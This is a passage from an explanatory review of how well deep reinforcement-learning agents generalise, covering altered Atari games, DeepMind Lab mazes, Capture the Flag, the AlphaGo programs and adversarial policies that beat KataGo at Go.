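Farebrother and colleagues also tested copies of the Freeway agent saved throughout training. In both heavy-traffic versions, scores first rose and then fell as training continued. The agent first learned something useful for all versions, then became more specialised in the default one.

This pattern is familiar from supervised learning, so the researchers tried two standard remedies, both forms of regularisation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units in the network during training, so that it cannot depend on a few of them. L2 regularisation adds a penalty for large weights. Together, the two methods raised scores in seven of the nine versions, but often only slightly, and they lowered scores in the default games. On standard Breakout, the average score after 50 million frames fell from 72.5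 without them to 34.1 with them.

Regularisation helped more when the agent could keep learning. Farebrother and colleagues fine-tuned the regularised networks by training them for another 50 million frames on each new version. These agents beat ones trained from scratch for the same 50 million frames in eight of the nine versions, and ones trained from scratch for 100 million frames in six. On Freeway with heavier traffic, the fine-tuned agent scored 25.4, while an agent trained from scratch for 100 million frames scored 7.5. The networks had therefore learned features that were useful in other versions, even though their policies often failed there.

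### Small changes to Amidar

Two modes of a game can differ in several ways, which makes it hard to find the cause of a failure. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed one thing at a time in Amidar, a game in which the player walks around a grid and earns points for covering each line segment for the first time, while avoiding five enemies. They built an editable copy of the game and trained an improved version of DQN on it.

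Witty and colleagues then removed some enemies, moved one enemy further along its path, added a line segment, filled in up to four segments in advance, or moved the player's starting position. None of these changes affects the rules. They regard changes to a game's dynamics as a separate problem, transfer learning.

In one example, filling in a single segment before the start cut the agent's reward by about a factor of ten, even though this put the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. With filled segments or a new starting position, the agent mostly stood still and often finished the episode without covering any segments. Its network also consistently overestimated how many points the agent would earn.

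Witty and colleagues checked whether the altered versions were simply harder by training a separate agent on each one. The agent trained with filled segments earned 77% of the original agent's usual reward, and the one trained with new starting positions earned 90%, so difficulty does not explain the original agent's failure on those two versions. The result for removed enemies is harder to interpret, because even an agent trained on that version earned only 14%.

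Part of the problem was that training lacked variety. Every training game had begun in the same state, and the enemies followed a fixed timetable. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random actions, the agent's reward almost doubled in all five altered versions. Making the network smaller also helped somewhat. More training from the unchanged start made the agent slightly worse at handling changes.

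### Easier games, lower scores

A lower score on a harder version of a game is hard to interpret, because a person would probably do worse too. Blüml and colleagues therefore looked mainly for changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty about the same. Their collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations on 33 games.

Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of agent that learn from pixels, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA, which was designed to train on many machines at once. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames. The tests covered 32 variations of 17 games and used sticky actions and random no-op starts, so an agent could not succeed by repeating a fixed sequence of actions. The researchers also recruited people to play both the original and varied versions of 15 of the games. Each cell below gives the score in the original game, followed by the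 score in the variation.

| Variation | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Pong, opponent stops after its shot | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
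| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Bank Heist, two extra police cars | 1,064 → 0 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 | 269 → 242 |

To compare changes across games, Blüml and colleagues first subtract the score of random play in each version. In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. DQN's lead over random play fell from 39.6 points to 5.6, a drop of 86%, while the human players' lead over random play rose from 5.4 to 8.4, a gain of 55%.

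A plausible explanation for the Pong result is that agents relied on the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height. The computer opponent normally moves its paddle up and down with the ball, and earlier work by the same research group found that agents had learned to use this cue. In the altered game, the opponent stays still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back, so its position no longer shows the ball's height. Methods that highlight the parts of the screen an agent responds to did not reveal the problem, because they marked the ball and both paddles, as one would hope.

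Learning to depend on a clue that happens to work in training is called shortcut learning. Other scores in the study suggest similar habits. In Freeway, PPO scored 39 when all the cars stopped at the edge, more than in the original game, but 8 when they stopped in other places. An agent that waits for nearby cars to pass would probably score this way, although the scores alone can't prove that PPO was doing this. In Space Invaders, moving the shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's average from 4,173 to 475. In River Raid, both DQN and PPO scored lower than random play when the colours were changed.

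Some variations caused little or no drop. IMPALA handled the parked cars in Freeway, lost little in Pong, and still averaged above the expert human level across all the variations. But it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive information about objects instead of the raw screen. One kind saw only colourless masks marking where the objects were. It scored 259 in standard Breakout and 256 with the red paddle and ball. Results were mixed when objects behaved differently. In Pong with the stopped opponent, the mask agent fell only from 19 to 12, while PPO working from pixels fell to −15. In Freeway with stationary cars, the mask agent fell from 33 to 0.

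### How fair was the comparison with people?

People did better on the modified versions of 13 of the 15 games, slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. The extra police in Bank Heist and the new maze in Ms. Pac-Man are hard to call simplifications, so a drop in an agent's score on either game is weaker evidence that it hadn't learned the game.

The human study included 128 of the 160 people recruited online, with at least eight per game. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. Since everyone played the variation last, some of the improvement may come from practice. People could also keep learning during those 15 minutes, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. The study's example of an instruction page, for Freeway, includes the sentence "All cars are stopped",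 a hint that no agent received.

People also started from low scores, so their scores could not fall as far. They averaged 8 points in Breakout, while DQN averaged 123. With the red paddle and ball, IMPALA's score fell to 76 but was still well above the human score of 10.

These differences make the size of the gap between people and agents uncertain, but they can't explain why agents scored zero with the monkeys or cars out of the way. A fairer comparison would vary the order of the two versions and count only each person's first few attempts at the variation.

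In *JAXtari*, a follow-up from the same group, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run quickly on graphics processors and be easy to edit. Blüml and colleagues could only change values in the console's memory, but JAXtari also lets researchers move the ladders in Kangaroo or change what earns points. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games again did worse overall on altered versions, with only rare improvements. In Kangaroo and Bank Heist, the agents learned the same shortcuts as those trained in the original emulator. These results extend the earlier finding to more kinds of change, but they are not an independent replication.

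Delfosse and colleagues do not expect agents to transfer directly between the emulator and their rewritten games. They say small differences in implementation are enough to prevent it, even though the two versions look and play alike.

### Should an agent be expected to handle variants?

One reply to these tests is that the agents earned reward only in the original games, so there is no reason to expect them to succeed in any other version. This largely explains the failures. In ordinary Pong, following the opponent's paddle can work as well as following the ball, so the reward doesn't favour following the ball. An agent that has only seen a paddle of one colour has no evidence that the colour is irrelevant.

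Some variations also remove the source of the agent's points. Blüml and colleagues note that agents in Kangaroo prioritise fighting enemies over rescuing the young kangaroo. Punching monkeys earns points, so the agents had learned what the reward encouraged, and without monkeys they had nothing to punch. Their scores of zero show that they had not learned to pursue the goal a person would see in the game, but not that they had trouble recognising what was on the screen.

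The reply works less well for Amidar, where the rules and rewards stayed the same and the agent failed because of one or a few filled segments. The reply also doesn't show that agents trained on one version must fail on others. The Schema Network trained only on standard Breakout, and the agents that saw object masks never trained with a red paddle. They handled the changes because their designers had built in the assumptions that a game consists of objects and that some details don't matter.

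People rely on similar assumptions, which they bring from outside the game. Large vision-language models also start with broad knowledge, but so far this has not made them better at the original games than agents trained on exactly those games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a benchmark in which PPO agents still rank first on 14 of 16 Atari games, even though the game pauses while the vision-language models choose their moves.

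The failures do not affect the landmark Atari finding that one learning method can produce good policies for dozens of games, but they do undermine the further conclusion that a policy with a superhuman score understands its game as a person would. Blüml and colleagues go further and conclude that agents don't generalise from past experience to new situations. That is too broad, because with sticky actions DQN regularly meets situations it has never seen in exactly that form, and it still plays well as long as the game itself stays the same.

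## Were the Labyrinth agents tested in mazes they had never seen?

Some Labyrinth agents played in mazes they had never seen, but most of the levels kept the same map throughout, and the best-known average score combines both kinds of level. Labyrinth is a platform for first-person 3D games that can generate a new maze for every episode, and DeepMind began publishing results from it in 2016. Atari games have few layouts, so researchers have to alter a game to test an agent on new ones.

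### A first-person world

Labyrinth runs on the engine of Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooting game. The agent receives a colour image of what lies in front of its character, usually 84 by 84 pixels, and can walk, turn, look up and down, and in some levels fire at opponents. The game waits for each action, as it does in standard Atari tests (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, *DeepMind Lab*, 2016). DeepMind renamed the platform DeepMind Lab in December 2016 and published its source code, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google DeepMind Makes AI Platform Publicly Available* (2016).

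An Atari screen usually shows most of what a player needs to know. In a maze, the agent sees only the corridor ahead, and two corridors can look alike, so remembering where it has been helps.

### A3C in random mazes

The first Labyrinth results came from A3C ("asynchronous advantage actor-critic"). *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as an alternative to DQN that needed fewer computing resources. A3C replaces DQN's experience replay with several copies of the agent running at once, 16 in the Atari experiments, each in its own copy of the game. The agents are in different situations at any moment, so together they supply varied experience. Each agent sends its corrections to a shared network without waiting for the others.

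The network has two outputs. The "actor" is the policy π(a | s), and the "critic" is V(s), an estimate of the future return from the current situation. After n steps, A3C calculates how much better things went than the critic expected. This quantity is the advantage:

A = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the critic estimates the value of the current position at 3.0. Over the next five steps, the agent picks up one apple, worth 1 point, on the third step and reaches a position that the critic estimates at 3.5. With γ = 0.99, the advantage is 0.99² × 1 + 0.99⁵ × 3.5 − 3.0, or about 1.31. Training makes the chosen action more likely when the advantage is positive, as it is here, and less likely when it is negative. One reward can therefore affect several earlier decisions at once, whereas DQN passes it back one step at a time.

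The full update to the policy follows the direction

∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × A + β∇H(π(sₜ))

H is the policy's entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely, and β is a small weight. This "entropy bonus" keeps the agent from settling too early on one behavior, such as always turning left.

For the mazes, Mnih and colleagues added an LSTM ("long short-term memory"), a layer that carries information from one step to the next. The network's weights change only through training. After enough practice in one maze, an agent can store the layout in its weights, but it can keep track of a new maze's layout only in its LSTM.

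Each episode lasted 60 seconds and took place in a newly generated maze of rooms and corridors. Each apple was worth 1 point and a portal 10. Entering the portal moved the agent to a random place in the same maze and restored the apples, so the best strategy was to find the portal and keep returning to it. The agent's final average score was about 50.

This was an early exception to same-environment testing. Memorising a route would not have helped, and the training score already measured performance on unseen levels, so no separate test was needed. The score is harder to interpret, because Mnih and colleagues give no human score for the task and conclude only that the agent had learned a reasonable strategy for exploring. An agent could score 50 by entering the portal five times, or by entering it three times and collecting 20 apples. The total also doesn't show whether the agent remembered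 the way back to the portal or found it again by wandering.

### UNREAL and its 13 levels

Agents rarely find rewards in a maze at first, so the network has little to learn from. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) gave A3C three extra tasks to learn using the same experience, and called the resulting agent UNREAL.

In pixel control, the agent divides the central part of the image into a 20-by-20 grid and learns which actions would change the pixels in each cell the most. Large changes often accompany important events. The agent uses these pixel-changing policies only to train the layers they share with its main policy, never to choose its actions.

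In reward prediction, the network sees three recent frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the examples come from moments with a reward, however rare those are in play. In value replay, the critic practises again on sequences from the last 2,000 steps. Training minimises a weighted sum of all the losses:

L = L(A3C) + λ₁L(value replay) + λ₂L(pixel control) + λ₃L(reward prediction)

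Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents separately on 13 levels.

| Kind of level | Levels | Map | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit gathering | 2 | Fixed | Collect apples and melons, avoid lemons |
| Maze, fixed goal | 3 | Fixed | Reach a goal that is always in the same place |
| Maze, moving goal | 3 | Fixed | Find a goal that moves every episode, then return to it |
| Random maze | 3 | New every episode | Explore, find the goal, then return to it |
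| Laser tag | 2 | Fixed | Tag opponents controlled by the game |

UNREAL's mean human-normalised score was 87%, compared with 54% for A3C, and its median was 92%, compared with 45%. The median doubled, but the mean was only 1.6 times as high, although the paper describes it as more than double. UNREAL also needed only about a tenth as much experience to match A3C's best results.

The paper's acknowledgements credit Amir Sadik and Sarah York, who also co-wrote the DeepMind Lab paper, with the expert human testing. They probably set a higher standard than the Atari tester did.

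The researchers ran training 50 times on each level, with randomly chosen learning rates and entropy weights. They reported the average of the three best runs over their last 100 training episodes, so a typical run would have scored lower. A3C had the same advantage, so the comparison between the two agents is fair, but the comparison with people is more generous to the agents.

Only three of the 13 levels had new maps. On the other ten, the last 100 training episodes used the same maps as the earlier ones, so the 87% mostly measures performance on maps the agents had already trained on. The two scores that Jaderberg and colleagues single out, 116% on a laser-tag level and 100% on a maze with a moving goal, come from fixed maps. They acknowledge that in a fixed maze an agent could store the layout in its weights.

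The platform's designers did vary some other features. In one laser-tag level, the opponents' colours and textures change every episode so that agents can't learn to recognise them by colour. The Atari agents trained without such variety, and some of them failed when Blüml and colleagues recoloured the objects.

High scores on these levels also don't show which abilities an agent has learned. Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Psychlab* by building a simulated psychology laboratory inside DeepMind Lab. UNREAL had worse eyesight than people who saw images at the same resolution, and it learned more slowly about small targets than about large ones. When the researchers gave it a sharper centre of vision, similar to that of the human eye, its laser-tag scores improved. Poor eyesight therefore caused some of its earlier shortfall, but a level score can't separate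 the effects of eyesight from those of tactics or navigation.

### Navigation in familiar mazes

Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) studied navigation more closely in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, using five mazes with fixed layouts. An agent that reached the goal earned 10 points and restarted from a new point, from which it had to find the goal again. The goal never moved in two of the mazes, and in the other three it moved between episodes but not within them.

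Their agents extended A3C with a second LSTM and with extra inputs for the agent's speed, last action and last reward. The most successful version also learned to predict the distance to the surfaces in view, which helped it learn about the maze's geometry. The table compares it with a plain A3C agent that had no memory. The percentages are relative to a professional game player and average the best five of 64 runs. The times come from the best run.

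| Maze | No memory | Best agent | Time to first reach the goal | Average time to return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 83% | 125% | 5.9 s | 5.4 s |
| Large, fixed goal | 47% | 116% | 10.9 s | 11.0 s |
| Small, moving goal | 57.5% | 91% | 14.0 s | 7.1 s |
| Large, moving goal | 40% | 59% | 15.4 s | 15.0 s |

An agent with no memory reached 83% of the professional's score in the small maze with a fixed goal. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the agent may have stored a good route in its weights or learned to follow walls, so a near-human score in a fixed maze is weak evidence that an agent can learn its way around a new place.

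The times taken to reach the goal are more informative. When the goal never moves, the agent knows the goal's location from the start, so the first trip takes about as long as later ones. When the goal is in a new place, an agent that remembers finding it should return faster. In the small maze, the best agent took half as long to return. In the large maze, it returned almost no faster, even though it had trained in that maze and only the goal's position was new. Mirowski and colleagues expected newly generated mazes to be harder still, because the agent would have to remember more with its limited memory.

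### The same approach in unseen mazes

Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, tested this prediction with a simplified version of the same agent. They generated 1,100 mazes, trained agents on up to 1,000 of them and held out 100 for testing. Besides the score, they measured how much faster an agent reached the goal once it had found it. If the agent reaches the goal N times in an episode, first at step τ₁ and last at step τ_N, the measure is

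latency ratio = (N − 1)τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁)

The ratio is the time to the first visit divided by the average time each later visit took. An agent that reached the goal at steps 300, 400, 500 and 600 took 300 steps the first time and an average of 100 steps each time after that, so its ratio would be 3. A ratio near 1 means that the first visit did not help with later ones.

When agents were trained and tested in one maze with a moving goal, the ratio was generally above 1, although the agents often missed the shortest route. In the 100 unseen mazes, Dhiman and colleagues found no measurable sign that agents used what they had learned about the layout. Scores rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, but did not rise significantly further at 500 or 1,000. The researchers suggest that the agents had learned a general way of exploring, and that 100 mazes provided enough variety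 to learn it.

They also took agents trained on 1,000 mazes and tested them in two very simple ones, each with two routes to the goal. The agents took the shorter route 50.4% of the time in one and 42.6% in the other, about as often as if they had chosen at random. In the first, they tended to set off in whatever direction they were facing.

Dhiman and colleagues describe this as a failure to transfer a skill to unseen maps. But they also tested agents trained on 1,000 mazes in ten of those mazes, and the ratio was again close to 1. The agents had apparently never learned to use a layout across so many mazes, so they had no such skill to transfer. The generalisation gap on this measure would have been small only because the agents did equally badly in training and held-out mazes.

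Given these findings, the A3C agent may have earned its points in new mazes by exploring well, without remembering where the portal was. However, the experiment tested only one agent design, without the speed input that Mirowski and colleagues used. A different design or longer training might have produced better results.

### Capture the Flag

DeepMind's most thorough test on new maps came from a team game. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) describes the work, which *Science* published in 2019. Two teams, usually of two players each, try to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it home. A player can tag opponents to send them back to their base, and the team with more captures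 after five minutes wins.

Agents trained on generated maps. The researchers generated a new indoor map, a maze of rooms and corridors, for each game and reserved some random seeds for testing. They generated 1,000 outdoor maps, with hills, rocks and cacti, in advance and reserved ten for testing.

The other players also varied. The researchers trained 30 agents together and drew the team-mates and opponents for each game from this population, favouring agents of similar skill so that the result was uncertain. Each agent played about 450,000 games, equivalent to more than four years of continuous play.

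An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because a single result at the end of a game gives little guidance about thousands of actions. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore let each agent's rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged, change during training. From time to time, they replaced a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one, with slightly altered rewards and settings. Reinforcement learning improved each agent's play under its current rewards, while the replacements favoured rewards that led to wins.

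The agents also had more memory than those in the earlier maze studies. Each had one LSTM that updated at every step and another that updated less often, and both could use an external memory. On 1,000 generated maps, trained agents mostly looked up memories formed near their own base and just outside the opponents' base. This suggests that they used information gathered during the game to find their way around a new map, although, unlike the latency ratio, it doesn't directly measure whether their routes became shorter.

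Forty people with experience of first-person games then played with and against the agents on indoor maps that were new to both the people and the agents. The participants weren't told which players were agents and could not talk to each other. Teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two people. A person beat two agents only when partnered with an agent, and such mixed teams had a 5% probability of winning. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) also reports a survey in which participants rated the agents as more collaborative than their human team-mates.

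The agents fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and hit 80% of the time, compared with 48% for people. Jaderberg and colleagues later trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds, but strong human players still won only 21% of their games against them. The agents also had far more practice, since each human participant played only nine games, two of them against the game's scripted opponents.

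### What happened when people had time to practise

Two professional games testers played for longer, facing the same pair of agents repeatedly on one complex map that the agents had not trained on. The testers could talk freely. After six hours, they could beat the agents consistently, having studied the routes the agents usually took, drawn maps and worked out how to carry the flag past the agents. When the researchers went back to using a new map for every game, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%, even after a total of 12 hours of practice.

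The new maps made it harder for people to exploit what they had learned about the agents. On the fixed map, the testers could adapt from game to game, while the agents, whose networks stayed the same, kept favouring the same routes. An average win rate against 40 people new to the agents could not have revealed this weakness.

Jaderberg and colleagues also removed the opponents and counted how many flags two agents could collect together on unseen indoor maps. The full agents averaged 37 flags per match without any training on this version, compared with 44 for agents of the same design trained only on it. When Blüml and colleagues removed the enemies from the Atari games Kangaroo and Seaquest, agents lost most or all of their score. Removing the opponents was probably easier to handle in Capture the Flag because the agents could still earn points in the usual way.

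Training on varied maps was not enough to produce this result. An agent trained on the same kind of maps by playing only against itself, with the game's standard points as its reward, collected 9 flags. An agent with the learned rewards and population training, but without the second, slower LSTM, collected 23.

### What new maps from the same generator test

Testing an agent on a new map shows whether it can manage without a memorised layout, but the new map still shares the other regularities that the generator builds into every map. In the indoor maps for Capture the Flag, one half is always a rotated copy of the other, the red team's base is red and the blue team's is blue, and corridors are yellow. An agent could learn to depend on any of these and still do well on every map reserved for testing. The designers prevented one such shortcut, using the sky as a compass, by rotating each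 map at random.

Testing for the remaining shortcuts requires maps that break the pattern, such as one with bases of the wrong colour or one without the symmetry. Dhiman and colleagues took a small step in this direction with two simple mazes. Jaderberg and colleagues went a little further in a different way, testing agents on larger maps than those in training and in teams of one to four players, and report that the agents coped well. Neither study changed the rules of movement or the look of the walls in a way comparable to the altered Atari games.

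Jaderberg and colleagues later extended their training methods to the full version of Quake III Arena, including maps designed for professional players. They report that agents could play several maps and game modes competitively. This is evidence that the methods work beyond generated maps, but it doesn't show how an agent trained only on generated maps would play on one designed by a person.

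## What did the victories at Go show?

Every game of Go starts from the same empty 19-by-19 grid. Two players take turns placing stones, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Almost everything unfamiliar in a game therefore comes from the opponent. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat leading professionals it had never played, which is good evidence that it could handle strong, unfamiliar opponents. Researchers later found that much weaker players can beat programs of this kind by leading them into positions that rarely came up in training.

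### How AlphaGo chooses a move

A typical Go position allows about 250 moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo narrows the search. A policy network picks out the moves worth considering, and a value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search doesn't have to reach the end of the game.

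The policy network first learned to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On held-out positions it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system. A copy of it then improved by self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Its weights ρ changed in the direction

∇ log p(aₜ | sₜ) × z

where z is +1 if the network went on to win the game and −1 if it lost. The rule resembles A3C's, with the final result in place of the advantage. The team varied the opponents because a network that plays only its latest version can overfit to it. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, without looking ahead at all.

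AlphaGo combines its networks through Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations by running many simulations. At each position s in the tree, a simulation follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, and P(s, a) is the probability the policy network gives it. N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

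Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations from a position. The favourite move has a probability of 0.6, 79 tries and an average result of 0.20, so it scores 0.20 + 0.6 × 10/80 = 0.275. An unlikely move has a probability of 0.1, two tries and an average of −0.02. It scores −0.02 + 0.1 × 10/3 = 0.313, so the search picks it over the favourite. If the next result is −0.5, the unlikely move's score drops to about 0.07 and the search goes back to the favourite.

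When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it in two ways. The value network estimates the outcome, and a much simpler policy, which takes only two millionths of a second per move, plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results and uses the average to update Q for every move on the path. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has tried most often.

The search worked better with the network trained only to imitate people than with the stronger self-play version. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a more varied set of promising moves, while self-play training favors a single best move. The self-play network was still needed because its games provided the training data for the value network.

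### When the value network memorised games

The team first trained the value network on complete human games, and it overfitted. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone but share a final result, so the network could reduce its error by memorising the results of individual games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on held-out ones.

The team then had the self-play network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. After training on these, the value network had an error of 0.226 on the training set and 0.234 on the test set, so the generalisation gap fell from 0.18 to 0.008. The training error rose, as expected if the network could no longer rely on memorisation. The test errors before and after the change are harder to compare, because the new positions came from self-play rather than human games.

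The team could detect this problem because the value network was trained by supervised learning, for which a held-out test set was standard. They judged the finished program by its results at Go, the game it had trained on, and had no equivalent held-out test for it.

### What AlphaGo's successors left out

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, began with random weights and learned entirely by self-play, without human games. It dropped most of AlphaGo's hand-designed input features, no longer played quick games to the end, and merged the policy and value networks into one network with two outputs.

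In this design, the tree search acts as the network's teacher. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so training pulls the network's move probabilities p towards the search's preferences π, and its value estimate v towards the final result z. Tan and Motani (2022), in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, give the loss as

L = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The last term penalises large weights, as does the L2 regularisation that Farebrother and colleagues added to DQN. As the network improves, the next search becomes stronger and gives the network better targets.

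AlphaZero removed details specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the value of a Go position, which isn't true in chess. Without such assumptions, the same method could learn chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as well as Go. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so AlphaZero, like DQN on Atari, was one learning method that produced several policies.

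AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position that follows each imagined move. MuZero instead learns a model that predicts the rewards, values and good moves its search needs. This allowed it to plan in Atari games as well, where the search has no simple set of rules to use, but it still had to learn each game by playing it.

| Program | Human games in training | Rules used in the search | Games |
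|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Supplied | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Supplied | Go |
| AlphaZero | No | Supplied | Go, chess, shogi |
| MuZero | No | Learned | Go, chess, shogi, Atari |

### Did the matches test generalisation?

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap, and Plaat recalls that experts had thought play at the highest level was at least ten years away. AlphaGo's later opponents Lee Sedol and Ke Jie were among the strongest players in the world.

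| Program | Opponent | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Fan Hui | October 2015 | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo, later version | Ke Jie | May 2017 | 3–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days of training | AlphaGo version that beat Lee | 2017 | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 online games against professionals | 2017 | 89–11 |

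*OPtions as REsponses* (Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites AlphaGo as an example of generalisation because it had never played the professionals it faced. This is reasonable, since professionals respond to the program's moves, and a game soon reaches new positions where a fixed list of moves like the Brute's would be useless. AlphaGo also runs a new search at every turn, so it doesn't depend only on what its networks have stored.

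But the matches used the same board and rules as training, and the professionals were all trying to play good Go, which AlphaGo had learned from millions of human positions. The three matches also totaled only 13 games, so people had little time to look for weaknesses.

There was also a theoretical reason to expect new opponents to cause little trouble. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a perfect strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent, and idealised forms of self-play provably approach such a strategy. A Go program also never has to coordinate with a stranger, as agents in mixed-motive games do. However, real self-play falls short of the ideal, and a program can play very well against strong opponents but still be vulnerable to others.

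### Trained on the best opponent, beaten by an easier one

*Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Solve Erdos-Selfridge-Spencer Games?* (Raghu, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a game simple enough that mathematicians have worked out perfect play. An attacker tries to move pieces to the top level of a board. On each turn, the attacker divides the pieces into two sets. The defender destroys one set, and the pieces in the other move up a level.

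With K levels to climb and nᵢ pieces at level i, the "potential" of a position is

φ = Σ nᵢ × 2^−(K − i)

A piece at the top counts as 1, a piece one level below as ½, and a piece two levels below as ¼. The potential, φ, is the sum of these values. If φ is less than 1, the defender can always win by destroying the set with the higher potential. The remaining set then has a potential of less than ½, which doubles to less than 1 when its pieces move up a level. A piece at the top would make the potential at least 1, so no piece can get there.

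For example, four pieces three levels below the top have a potential of 4 × ⅛ = ½. If the attacker divides them into two pairs, the defender destroys one pair and the other moves up, so the potential is still 2 × ¼ = ½. After another even split, one piece remains. The attacker has to put it in a set by itself, and the defender destroys it.

Raghu and colleagues trained defenders against a perfect attacker, which makes the two sets as equal as possible. They then tested the defenders against an attacker that divides the pieces unevenly, with only 10% to 40% of the potential in the smaller set. This attacker should be easier to beat because the right choice is more obvious, yet the defenders did significantly worse. They sometimes even chose to destroy an empty set instead of one with a piece in it.

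A perfect attacker gives the defender little practice at judging uneven splits, which probably explains the result. Defenders did noticeably better against the unfamiliar attacker when they had trained against one that was itself learning and played in more varied ways.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a similar weakness in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any person. KataGo learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

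The adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since imitating KataGo would have produced another normal player. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could see that network's output for any position, but could not inspect its weights.

An untrained adversary would lose every game to a top program, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once the adversary won often enough, they moved it to a stronger version, and later let KataGo search more deeply. The adversary also learned to predict details such as who would own each point at the end, so it could learn even from a lost game.

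The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training used. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. Wang and colleagues blocked this tactic with a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

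Repeating the training against the protected program produced a much more effective attack. The new adversary builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. It then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from the outside and captures the whole ring. A person can see the danger and has many chances to save the stones, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. That estimate often falls only one move before the capture.

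This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo ran 4,096 search simulations, or "visits", per move. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. More search helps, but the search relies on the same network, which evaluates the ring incorrectly.

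The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had argued that such cycles should become less common in Go as players improve.

People can use the attack too. A Go expert on the research team learned it from the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving KataGo nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. The same method worked against Leela Zero, another strong program, and other players later used it against several more.

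The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues from these results that the programs aren't superhuman. Whether that's right depends on what "superhuman" means, since KataGo is far better than people at ordinary Go but vulnerable to a trick that a novice could learn to avoid.

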